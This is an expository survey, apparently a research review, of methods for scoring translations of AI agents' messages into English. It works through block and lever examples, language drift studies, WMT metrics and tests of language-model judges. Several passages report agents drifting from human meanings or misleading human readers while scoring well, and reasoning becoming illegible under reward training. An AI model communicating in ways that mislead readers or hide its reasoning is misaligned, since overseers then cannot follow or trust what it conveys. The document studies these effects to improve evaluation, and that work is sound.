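One way to score a summary is to measure how much more probable it is given its own document than given a typical one. The same method works when the translator is a language model, with messages in place of documents, and needs no extra training. But it then measures I(M;T), the information that the text T carries about the message M, so a translation can score higher for preserving details that have nothing to do with the speaker's state, such as which of two synonyms the speaker used.

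On questions about patient records, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as one with 1.5 billion. Asking for summaries of three, six or nine sentences hardly changed the total information. However, the estimate can't exceed log N, and the largest Qwen2.5 models reached that limit, so their longer summaries could have contained more information without raising the score.

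He and colleagues also sorted the summarizing model's errors. In 36.3% of them, the summary contained a wrong answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 30.4% it left out necessary details. A wrong answer can mislead a reader in a way that an omission doesn't, and a figure for information loss wouldn't distinguish the two.

The loss can be roughly estimated in bits for the secret-word experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, in which each copy of a model concealed one of three words. The descriptions named the right word at 12 to 25% of positions and a wrong one at no more than 2.8%. Choosing among three equally likely words takes 1.58 bits. If naming the word is the only clue, descriptions that name it a quarter of the time carry at most 0.25 × 1.58 = 0.4 bits each on average. If the activation fully identifies the word, the average loss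 is therefore at least 1.2 bits per description. Reading more descriptions helps, since at the 25% rate at least one of ten would name the word in 94% of cases if the positions were independent.

For messages between agents, the available evidence is the gap in task success between sending Interlat's hidden states and sending the same plan as text. That gap can't be converted into an amount of lost information. With Qwen2.5-7B in unfamiliar environments, the receiver did about 3 points worse with the text than with the hidden states. But when Du and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random vectors that had matching statistics, the receiver did only half a point worse than with the real ones. Most of the text's disadvantage in that test therefore had little to do with the task information in the message.

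## How the criteria disagree on the same translations

Sometimes no available translation leads the listener to both a true belief and the right action. In Andreas and colleagues' lever game, the speaker has a name for each of three shapes, while the listener has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. For a large hexagon, only the false word "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever.

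Players with only these two words win at most two games in three, so the shape with few sides must be large and the shape with many sides must be small. The table assumes the three shapes are equally common.

| Word for the hexagon | Belief (hexagon, other many-sided shape, few-sided shape) | KL from the original belief, in bits | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own name | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |
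| "many" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 50% |
| "few" | 0, 0, 1 | infinite | 100% |

Over the whole game, a translator that always picks the true word wins 67% of rounds, because the listener has to guess after every "many". A translator that calls both large shapes "few" wins 83%, or 100% if the listener happens to pull "small" whenever it hears "many".

Both translators lose the same amount of information, 0.67 of the message's 1.58 bits, because each uses one word for two of the shapes. The infinite divergence comes entirely from misreading. A listener who knew that the translator calls both large shapes "few" would take the word to mean "large" and would no longer believe anything false.

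Adding the word "large" to the listener's language would also remove the conflict. "Large" is true of the hexagon, is no further from the original belief than "many" (1 bit), and always leads the listener to the right lever. An evaluator who finds that a false translation scores higher than the true ones should check whether the translator's phrase list is missing a word.

### Five translators, one message

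Readers can check every score in this constructed example by hand. An agent sees blocks that are red or blue, large or small, and on the left or the right, with all eight combinations appearing equally often. Its message gives the block's color and size but not its side, so it carries 2 bits. The listener has to sort the blocks by size. People who captioned pictures of the blocks mentioned color and side, as in "a red block on the left".

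Five translators render the message for "red and large". Translator A is accurate. B swaps the two colors. C leaves out the size and adds a side at random. D leaves out the color. E swaps both the colors and the sizes. Each translator treats the other three messages the same way, so its scores are the same for all four.

| | Translation | Word overlap (F1) | Task success | Co-trained round trip | Information lost (bits) | Misreading (bits) | Belief divergence (bits) |
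|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a large red block" | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | "a large blue block" | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| C | "a red block on the left" | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| D | "a large block" | 0.44 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| E | "a small blue block" | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.32 | 5.32 |

Word-overlap F1 is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the translation and the caption. A has four words and shares three of them with the six-word caption, so it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.60. B and E also have four words but share only "a" and "block", so they score 0.40. D shares the same two words but is one word shorter, so it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 6) = 0.44. C scores 1 when its guess about the side is correct and 0.83 when it isn't, for an average of 0.92.

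**Task success** depends on a listener that takes the text at face value. It learns the right size from translations A, B and D, has to guess after C, and is always wrong after E.

In the round-trip test, a co-trained back-translator learns to undo the swaps, so it restores every message from A, B and E. From C or D, it recovers one attribute and gets the other right only by chance. Information loss follows the same pattern, because C keeps only the color and D only the size.

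**Belief divergence.** The message leaves two of the eight possible states open, each with a probability of 0.5. The reader gives 90% of the weight to the text and 10% to its earlier belief, in which all eight states are equally likely. A state that the text rules out therefore keeps a probability of 0.1/8 = 0.0125. If the reader gave the text full weight, every false text would have an infinite score.

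- After A, each of the two correct states has a probability of 0.9/2 + 0.0125 = 0.4625, and the divergence is log₂(0.5/0.4625) = 0.11.
- After B or E, each has 0.0125, and the divergence is log₂(0.5/0.0125) = 5.32.
- After C, one has 0.4625 and the other 0.0125, so the divergence is the average of 0.11 and 5.32, or 2.72.
- After D, each has 0.9/4 + 0.0125 = 0.2375, and the divergence is log₂(0.5/0.2375) = 1.07.

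Misreading is the belief divergence minus the information lost. The 90% weight is arbitrary, but any weight between 0 and 100% puts A first, then D, then C, with B and E tied for last.

### Why the ranks change

C has by far the highest word overlap because it mentions the side, as the captions do. It names the wrong side but still scores 0.83, compared with 0.60 for A, the accurate translation. Mentioning the size lowers A's score, since "a red block" would have scored 0.67. On the task, C drops to fourth place because it leaves out the only attribute the listener needs.

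C and D each lose one bit, so the round trip gives them the same score. The belief score separates them by 1.65 bits because D's reader knows that the color is unspecified, while C's reader is confident about a side that the translator made up. D leads on the task only because of which task happened to be chosen. If the listener had to sort by color, C would score 1 and D would score 0.5.

B ties for first place on the task, the round trip and information loss. The task never uses the color, the co-trained back-translator has learned the color swap, and information loss assumes an ideal reader who has learned it too. B ties for last place on word overlap, which compares it with the captions, and on belief, because only these two scores depend on the ordinary meaning of "blue".

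Whether B or D is better depends on whether it is worse to mislead a reader or to leave something out. B preserves both bits, so it scores better on the round trip and on information loss. D scores better on belief because its reader knows less than the message conveyed but believes nothing false. D also scores slightly higher on word overlap, but only because its text is shorter.

B and E differ only in their task scores. Their belief scores are equally bad because the reader gives the true states a probability of 0.0125 in both cases, whether one word is wrong or two. But for a listener who sorts by size, one translator is always right and the other always wrong. So the belief score can't replace a test of the task, even though it is the only score that puts A alone in first place.

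Averaging the scores would hide these disagreements. The mean of word overlap, task success and round trip is 0.87 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for D, so B comes a close second even though it gets every color wrong. An independent back-translator would help because it would restore none of B's or E's messages.

In the driving game of Andreas and colleagues, choosing the most likely message gave a pattern of scores similar to B's. It scored slightly below random translation on belief but level with belief matching on completed games. Completion rates hardly differed between the methods, though, and research on language drift offers clearer cases of disagreement between the criteria.

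### When success rises and meaning drifts

Language drift occurs when agents that start with a human language are trained to succeed at a task and gradually stop using words the way people do. A translator trained to maximize its listener's success may drift for the same reason.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one agent translate French captions into English and another translate that English into German. Both agents first learned from human translations, then trained together with a reward that depended only on the German. The BLEU score for the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one model, the first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child". In both published examples, the second agent still produced the correct German word, *Kind*. An English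 reader would have been misled, as with translator B.

Most of the improvement did not require drift. When Lee and colleagues kept the first agent fixed and trained only the second, the German score reached 22.37, about three quarters of the full gain, and the English did not change. Rewarding the first agent for writing probable English that matched the picture brought the English score back up to 23.65 and the German score to 27.87, better than with unrestricted drift. Rewarding only probable English gave more fluent sentences, but they could still lose content, such as the color of a man's jacket.

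Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, also improved task completion while reducing drift. They periodically copied the agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's output.

A text can mislead people even if it stays fluent and true. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) let a speaker choose among human captions of a target picture to help a listener tell the target from a similar picture. They rewarded the speaker when a listener trained alongside it picked the right picture, and varied how much of each agent could change during training.

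| What the reward could change | Success with the co-trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's vision network | 96% | 88% |

The agents got better at picking the target while people got worse, even though every message was a correct human caption of it. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people could only guess. The agents must have used the sentence to signal something else, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. A reference score can't detect it, because the message is one of the reference captions. But people's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance if each figure rests on 400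 human choices, as in the main comparison.

The effect was larger when the reward could change the speaker's language as well. A speaker trained only to write captions succeeded in 77% of difficult games with its co-trained listener and 78% with people. Another speaker started as a captioner and was then trained on the reward without restraint. It succeeded in 82% of these games with its listener but only 62% with people. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore use the gap between success with the co-trained listener and success with people as a rough measure of pragmatic drift.

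They also tested a listener trained on human captions and then kept fixed. Its success significantly predicted how well people would do. When they used it to train speakers in place of the co-trained listener, the speakers' success with people rose for three of the four designs and fell from 71% to 68% for the other.

Drift can even improve task performance. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) trained two agents on a strategy game. One agent, the instructor, picks a written order, such as to build a certain kind of soldier, and the other, the executor, carries it out. When trained only to imitate human games, the agents won 30.3% of games against programmed opponents. Further joint training to win raised this to 65.7%, but the executor began to build units other than the ones it was ordered to build. The meaning of "swordman" was especially likely to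 drift, because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game and an executor that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" tends to do better. An interchange test would therefore give that mistake a better score.

### Does better performance require drift?

Results from Lee and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues suggest that agents can do better without drifting. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue the opposite for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The training they study rewards only the final answer, so nothing keeps the reasoning close to ordinary language. They prove that drift has no upper limit under this reward, but does have one when models train on a fixed set of written solutions. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach.

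The second result depends on defining drift as the KL divergence between human and model output, with the human distribution first. This measure also counts a model as drifting when it stops making human mistakes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and a model does so 99.9% of the time, with reasoning that is just as clear. The answers alone contribute 0.53 bits of drift, and this amount grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must become unreadable to earn the highest reward. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, right answers after typical human reasoning would show that the reasoning no longer means what it used to. But a model could also reach those answers through correct reasoning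 that people can follow.

Sullivan and Koller tested three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They measured legibility by having other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guess which answer it led to. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was less legible after reward training than after training on written solutions. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior to earn its reward.

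Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy, from about 8% to 23% for Llama. But Llama reached 32%, with more legible reasoning, when it was trained on written solutions, so this comparison doesn't show that better performance requires drift. The test also penalizes reasoning just for reaching its answer later, and it had no human participants.

Evidence from larger models more strongly supports a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller cite a report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and that penalizing the mixing made its output more readable but hurt its performance. They also cite a study in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered performance, which suggests the passages were useful to the models. An evaluator can't assume that text is meaningless just because people can't follow it, or that it means what it appears to mean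 just because the model performs well.

### When a false translation is good enough

In a talk on their method, Andreas and colleagues list three reasons to translate machine messages: to work with autonomous systems, to diagnose their errors, and to learn from their solutions. A false translation can serve the first purpose. If the hexagon game ends when the listener pulls the lever, a false belief about the number of sides does no harm, while the true word makes the listener lose half of the hexagon rounds. Andreas and colleagues accept that optimizing for action would be the natural choice if coordination were the only goal. Their guarantee for belief matching doesn't help here, because "many" has a divergence of 0.69 nats, and at that value the listener could still lose the entire reward.

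But a false translation is reliable only for the task it was chosen for. If the levers were labeled "few sides" and "many sides", the listener would get every hexagon wrong after "few" and right after "many".

It can also fail in the original task if the reader has another source of information. Suppose the reader in the block example can see each block's color from a distance, but not its size. The block is red, and translator B's text reads "a large blue block". Under the 90% weighting, a red block is compatible only with the 10% of the reader's belief that ignores the text, and that 10% treats both sizes as equally likely. The reader has to guess the size, so B's task success falls from 1 to 0.5, while translator A's stays at 1.

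A false translation can be worse than none for diagnosing errors. If the agent often misjudges the size of red blocks, someone who reads B's texts will see errors about "blue" blocks and look for a fault in how the agent handles blue. Someone trying to learn the agent's strategy will also learn the wrong rule.

A false translation that preserves the task outcome is defensible when the reader acts on it once, in a fixed task, and has no other evidence about the same facts. In any other setting, evaluators should report the belief score along with task success, so that users can see whether the translator succeeded by misleading the reader.

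### Richer tasks

Task scores and belief scores disagree less when the task uses more of the message. The table shows each translator's success in four versions of the block task, with a reader who takes the text at face value and guesses whatever it leaves out.

| The listener has to name | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the size | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| the color | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
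| one of the two, chosen at random each round | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| both in the same round | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, A is alone in first place and B shares last place with E, as on the belief score. The only difference is that C and D tie. Naming color and size can't reveal that the side in C is made up, because the listener never acts on the side.

A bet that the listener may decline does reveal it. Suppose a correct bet on the side wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 2. Readers of the other four translators consider both sides equally likely and decline. C's reader is 95% sure of the side in the text, expects to gain 0.85 points, and accepts. The side is random, so the bet is wrong half the time and this reader loses an average of 0.5 points per round.

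The same method works for any false belief. If the reader's belief differs from the one that the message justifies, the two beliefs imply different probabilities for some event. At odds between those probabilities, a reader with one belief would accept a bet on the event and a reader with the other would decline it. Only a translation that induces the justified belief leads to the best choice on every possible bet. An evaluator can't offer every bet, but can include a question for each attribute in the message and a bet on something the message leaves open.

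The listener must not have trained with the translator. A listener that has learned B's swap will name every color correctly, so a richer task won't reveal the swap. Jacob and colleagues used a small signaling game to study a separate question, whether a richer task can prevent such a convention from forming.

An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". An executor then pushes one of the buttons, and each shape has one correct button. Let *i* be the probability that the instructor sends the phrase for the correct button, and *e* the probability that the executor does what the phrase says. The pair wins if both happen or neither does, so with equally common shapes

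expected reward = *i* × *e* + (1 − *i*) × (1 − *e*)

The reward is 1 when the instructor is always right (*i* = 1) and the executor always obeys (*e* = 1). It is also 1 when *i* and *e* are both 0, in which case "push red" means the blue button. Training raises *i* if *e* is above one half and raises *e* if *i* is above one half. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with reversed meanings whenever *i* + *e* starts below 1. For example, if the executor obeys 60% of the time and the instructor is right 30% of the time at the start, their reward rises from 0.46 to 1 as the phrases lose their ordinary meanings.

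A second instructor can share the executor but play a version in which each shape has the opposite button. If the two instructors start with the same habits, their initial influences on the executor cancel out, and the executor's own starting point decides the outcome. If it initially obeys more than half the time, the phrases keep their ordinary meanings. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each.

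Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in their strategy game by giving one executor three instructors, each playing under different rules. For each unit named in an order, they measured how often the executor built a different one, then added up these frequencies. The total was 1.98 with three instructors and 2.98 with one. A perfectly literal executor would score zero.

The executors also played with instructors they hadn't trained with. The executor from the varied training had a win rate 12 to 15 percentage points higher, but it had also played three times as many games in total, the same number under each set of rules. Compared with an executor that had played three times as many games under a single set, its lead was only 1.5 to 4 points. Most of the benefit in that test may therefore come from extra practice.

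## Checking that the score itself can be trusted

When two scores disagree about a translation, an evaluator needs independent evidence of which to believe. Machine translation researchers get it from people who compare translations with their sources. Nobody can read a machine protocol, so an evaluator of machine messages has to construct cases with known answers. The evaluator can still learn which mistakes to avoid from earlier work on human languages.

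### How machine translation tests its metrics

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a shared task that compares metrics with human ratings. The 2025 task covered 16 language pairs, about 20 translation systems per pair and 48 metrics (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Annotators marked the errors in each translation. For two of the language pairs, the rating was calculated from these marks, generally by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. For the other 14, annotators also gave an overall rating from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

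The organizers then test each metric in two ways. At the system level, they check whether it gives the better of two translation systems a higher score. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares two levels of confidence that one system beats the other, one based on the human ratings and one on the metric. If the ratings give 97% confidence and the metric gives 60%, the pair counts as 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. At the segment level, they check whether the metric gives the better of two translations of the same passage a higher score, with credit for correctly predicted ties.

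A metric can do well on one test and poorly on the other. In 2025, metrics based on large language models led at the system level, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three simpler metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, took the top places at the segment level. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't yet have a full explanation. For machine messages, a score that helps people choose between two translators may still not help them decide whether to believe a particular translation.

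### How agreement with people can mislead

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that BLEU, the word-overlap metric, could badly misjudge a good system. In a 2005 evaluation, the system that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. They also showed how little BLEU restricts word order. If a translation of n words shares b pairs of neighboring words with the reference, dividing it wherever a pair doesn't match gives n − b blocks, and any order of these blocks gets at least the same score. The tennis translation "A man on a court with a tennis racket" has nine words and six matching pairs, which gives three blocks and six possible orders, including "man on a court with a tennis racket A". A sentence of 25 words with 12 matching pairs has over six billion possible orders.

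One very bad system can also make a metric look good, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020. This table shows how, using invented numbers.

| Translator | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 83 | 30 |
| Q | 82 | 31 |
| R | 81 | 32 |
| S | 80 | 33 |
| T | 20 | 10 |

The metric ranks P, Q, R and S in exactly the wrong order, so its correlation with the human ratings of these four is −1. Adding T raises the correlation to 0.99. An evaluator can see the problem by counting pairs, because the metric orders only four of the ten pairs of translators correctly. Translations of untrained agents' messages would have the same effect as T. They are a useful baseline, but an evaluator should leave them out when correlating one score with another.

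Human ratings can be wrong too. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in the output of leading systems, with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from earlier crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did, so an evaluator who judged those metrics against the crowd's ratings would have underrated them.

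A metric can even agree with people without comparing the translation with anything. Perrella and colleagues introduced "sentinel" metrics in 2024 to detect this. One predicts the human rating from the source sentence alone, and another from the translation alone. Suppose people rate two translations of an easy sentence at 90 and 86, and two translations of a hard one at 50 and 46. A metric that uses only the source might score both translations of the easy sentence at 88 and both translations of the hard one at 48. Its scores would have a correlation of 0.995 with the human ratings, although it can't distinguish between translations of the same sentence. Comparing only translations of the same source, as WMT now does at the segment level, removes this advantage. An evaluator of machine messages should likewise compare translations of the same message, since some situations are easier to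 describe than others.

It is harder to rule out that a metric responds only to the translation, because fluent text often is better. The 2025 task included test sets designed to expose weaknesses in metrics, which showed that current metrics can still give high scores to fluent text with irrelevant content. This is a serious weakness for scoring translations of machine messages, because the translators produce fluent text whether or not they have recovered any of the message's meaning.

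### Quality and successful communication

Even a metric that agrees with experts about quality may not predict whether a translation serves its purpose. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), four models translated 360 short English stories, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers counted the people in each translation. A translation that switches from "her" to "his" partway through seems to describe two people. EuroLLM had the highest quality scores in all three languages, but readers got the right count for only 77 to 81% of its translations. Gemma 3's quality scores were at most two points lower, and readers got the right count for 87 to 89% of its translations.

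Mohammed and colleagues also had seven language-model agents play a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, with a translator between two groups that used different languages. In 46 cases, the translator rendered "disarmament" as its opposite, an error that can change a player's plans. Across 75 games, the frequency of this error had almost no correlation with the quality score (0.08) but correlated significantly with the number of conflicts on the board (0.34). Prefaces such as "here is the translation", which are harmless to a player, showed the opposite pattern, correlating at −0.93 with the quality score and at 0.04 with conflicts. The −0.93 may be largely due to one of the five translation models, Llama 2, which had much lower quality scores than the others.

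Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, compared quality ratings with comprehension more directly. They collected 1,738 exchanges, each in four steps:

1. A sender reads a request of 40 to 60 words aloud in English, for example to a pharmacist or a hotel. One of four systems translates the recording into Portuguese.
2. A Portuguese speaker reads the translation and answers up to ten questions about its key information.
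3. A bilingual validator rates the translation from 0 to 100 and marks which answers are correct.
4. The sender rates satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation, from 1 to 5. The sender does this once with only the translation and again after seeing the results of steps 2 and 3.

The usability score is the average of the final three ratings. The share of correct answers had a rank correlation of 0.63 with this score, compared with 0.56 for the validator's rating and 0.42 to 0.49 for the automatic metrics. After adjusting for differences between speakers, topics and systems, Attanasio and colleagues found that going from the worst to the best share of correct answers was associated with a 2.94-point rise in usability, compared with 2.11 points for the same change in the validator's rating.

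They also divided the translations into thirds by the validator's rating. In the top third, correct answers had an effect of 3.06 points and the validator's rating had an effect of only 0.32. This comparison is less fair because the rating varies little within a group defined by that rating.

The usability score is also an imperfect standard. The senders didn't know Portuguese, so their final ratings depended on the results they had just seen. Attanasio and colleagues reply that the senders also saw the validator's rating, so seeing the results can't alone explain why the answers predicted usability better than the rating did. But people may find failed questions easier to interpret than a number between 0 and 100, and the senders never saw the automatic metrics. The study therefore supports scoring by questions about content, but it doesn't establish how much better they are than ratings.

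In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), a language model judges translated film dialogue against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria covering facts, the purpose and tone of an utterance, and its social appropriateness. The study used 5,624 scenarios in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, with an average of 16 criteria each. One Korean translation of the remark that we can't change the past scored 0.895 on a standard quality metric, which put it in the top quarter. But it met only 2 of its 23 criteria because it sounded too cold.

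The checklist results correlated with the standard metrics for weak translation systems, but the correlation fell sharply as the systems improved. Depending on the metric, 10 to 12% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations scored in the top quarter met at most 60% of their criteria, while 62 to 70% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. Pooling strong and weak systems made every metric look more accurate than it was, for the same reason that including translator T did in the table. So a score that can distinguish a working translator of machine messages from a broken one may not show which of two good ones is better.

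### Testing a judge without bilingual readers

Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find annotators fluent in both languages of every pair who could assess the exchanges as a whole, so they checked their judge in ways that an evaluator of machine messages can copy. They ran four tests on three candidate models:

- **Input dropout** removes the evidence that a criterion depends on. A judge that still answers yes isn't using the evidence.
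- **Rewording** changes the phrasing of a criterion but not its meaning, so the verdict should stay the same.
- **Polarity inversion** reverses the criterion, for example from "the translation keeps the request" to "the translation loses the request". The correct answer then changes from yes to no.
- **Planted violations** introduce one error into a translation. The judge should change its verdict on the criterion concerned and leave the others alone.

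| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording | Accuracy lost after inversion, in points | Planted violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 | 81% |

All three judges passed the dropout test. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6% when the criteria were inverted, so it must often have answered yes regardless of the criterion. The other three tests would not have revealed this, since DeepSeek detected as many planted violations as Gemini. Haznitrama and Oh chose Gemini as their main judge.

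Native speakers of the target languages also assessed the translations without the source text. They agreed with Gemini on 75.4% of items, and with each other on 69 to 77% in the three languages for which the study reports that figure. The comparison is limited because 18 to 43% of the kinds of criteria required knowledge of the source. It shows that Gemini assesses the translations roughly as people do, but gives little evidence that Gemini can check them against the source.

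A judge that misses planted errors also understates the differences between translators. If it detects a share s of false claims and wrongly rejects a share f of true ones, a translator whose claims are false with probability p will have an apparent error rate of

s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.81 and an assumed f of 0.05, translators with true error rates of 10% and 40% appear to have rates of 12.6% and 35.4%. They stay in the right order because the judge detects errors at the same rate for both. But suppose it detects 90% of false claims and only 50% of omissions. A translator with 20 false claims then appears to have 18 errors, while one with 30 omissions appears to have 15. Evaluators should therefore measure detection separately for each kind of error.

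### Judging a translation by its order

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, consider how to check a translator of whale calls when nobody knows what the whales mean, a problem close to that of machine protocols. Their test, ShufflEval, uses only the English output. The evaluator divides a conversation into turns and has the translator translate each turn separately. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns in a random order and picks the more coherent version. If the translations carry real content, the original order should usually win, giving a score above the 0.5 expected by chance.

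Paradise and colleagues tried this on languages for which reference translations exist. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little available text, such as Santali and Tulu, and had 15 language models translate them paragraph by paragraph. For each translation, the judge compared the original order with ten random orders, and did each comparison twice, swapping the positions the second time. They correlated the result with a score based on the English version of the article.

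| What the correlation compares | Wikipedia languages | Constructed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single articles | 0.54 | not reported |
| Averages for each translating model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The shuffle test works better for ranking translators than for judging one translation, because ten random orders give a noisy measurement. If the original order wins 80% of the time in the long run, a single article's score has a standard error of about 0.13.

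A translator can pass the test by inventing fluent text. If it reads the whole conversation at once, it could ignore the calls and write a coherent story whose order makes sense. Translating turn by turn is meant to prevent this, because a translator can't easily invent turns that fit together without seeing the others. But it can still exploit any clue to a turn's position. Paradise and colleagues give the example of segments that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score.

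In the driving game, an agent's early messages may differ from its late ones only because the car has moved. A translator could learn to write "I'm setting off" for the early messages and "I'm nearly there" for the late ones, invent everything else, and still pass. A translator that consistently swapped "left" and "right" would also pass, because the conversation would be just as coherent.

The shuffle test can also fail a perfect translation when the order of the messages doesn't matter. Order doesn't matter when cows repeat "I'm here, where are you?", or in a referential game, where every round is independent. An evaluator can use the test only for protocols with several connected messages, and only as a quick check for translations without content.

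Paradise and colleagues designed the test partly to spare animals from playback experiments, which can disturb them. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, including that an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, learning from observations instead of experiments cuts the cost to a quarter and raises the translator's loss by at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a machine protocol, sending a message to the native listener takes only computing time and harms nobody, so an evaluator has little reason to avoid it.

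### Building a protocol with known meanings

The missing bilingual judge can be replaced by a protocol whose meanings the evaluator knows. The planted-error tests then apply to the whole score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a protocol as a table of situations and messages. Train a second one in a small artificial world and count what each symbol goes with. Include the complications of real protocols, such as synonyms, occasional wrong symbols, and symbols whose meaning depends on their neighbors.
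2. Write an accurate translation of each message from the table, with hedges where the message is uncertain.
3. Make worse versions by leaving out one fact, then two, and by making one fact false, then two. Also add details that the message doesn't contain. Some of these should be true of the situation, because a score must not reward a lucky guess.
4. Paraphrase every version, and have someone else confirm that the meaning is unchanged.
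5. Compute the score for all versions, without giving it access to the table.
6. For each message, check that every added error makes the score worse, and by more than a paraphrase does.

The score only needs to get undisputed comparisons right. People may disagree about whether one false claim is worse than two omissions, but a translation with two omissions is worse than the same translation with only one of them. If the score correctly orders 59 randomly chosen pairs of this kind, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such pairs is below 5%.

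The block example from the previous section, with the same reader, can serve as a small test. The message gives color and size, the captions mention color and side, and the listener sorts by size. The last column shows an added score modeled on Ouvia's questions. For it, the reader has to give the color, size and side, and the right answer for the side is "not stated" because the message doesn't contain it.

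| Translation | Planted error | Word overlap | Task success | Belief divergence (bits, lower is better) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a large red block" | none | 0.60 | 1 | 0.11 | 3 of 3 |
| "a red block" | one omission | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| "a block" | two omissions | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1 of 3 |
| "a small red block" | one false claim | 0.60 | 0 | 5.32 | 2 of 3 |
| "a small blue block" | two false claims | 0.40 | 0 | 5.32 | 1 of 3 |
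| "a large red block on the left" | side added at random | 0.85 | 1 | 2.23 | 2 of 3 |

In five comparisons, the better text is beyond dispute: each text with one error against the accurate text, and each text with two errors against the one with a single error of the same kind. Word overlap gets two right, ties on one and gets two wrong, because it scores both the omission and the addition above the accurate text. Task success gets two right and ties on three. The belief score gets four right but gives the texts with one and two false claims the same score, as it did for translators B and E.

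Only the questions rank all five correctly. But they give an omission and a false claim the same score, so an evaluator should report wrong answers separately from missing ones. They also work only if someone thought to ask about the side.

Another check is to paraphrase a translation and see whether its score changes. "A big red cube" means the same as "a large red block" here, but its word overlap with the caption is only 0.40, the same as for the text with two false claims. The other three scores don't change if the reader knows the words in the paraphrase. Denamganaï found that a round-trip score had the same fault as word overlap.

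The test material needs checking as well. Paradise and colleagues had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens, to get systems quite unlike human speech. The source texts in one language contained their own English translations, which the researchers had to remove. GPT-5 also judged the order of the translated sentences, so the texts and the standard of coherence came from the same model. An evaluator should use different models to write the protocol, plant the errors and judge the result, and should search the messages for leaked text.

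### From a known protocol to an unknown one

A score that passes on a known protocol may still fail on a new one, but some parts of the score are more likely to remain reliable than others. For the belief score, an evaluator can test the estimate of readers' beliefs without any protocol by asking people questions about the texts. The result applies to similar texts, whatever their source. The estimate of what the message justifies depends on the protocol. To test it, the evaluator can hide a known protocol's table, estimate the meanings from recorded games as if the protocol were unknown, and compare the estimates with the table.

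This check is more informative with several protocols of different kinds. The evaluator adjusts the score using all but one of them, then tests it on the one left out. If the score fails whenever the omitted protocol has symbols whose meaning depends on neighboring symbols, it can't be trusted on a trained protocol that may have such symbols.

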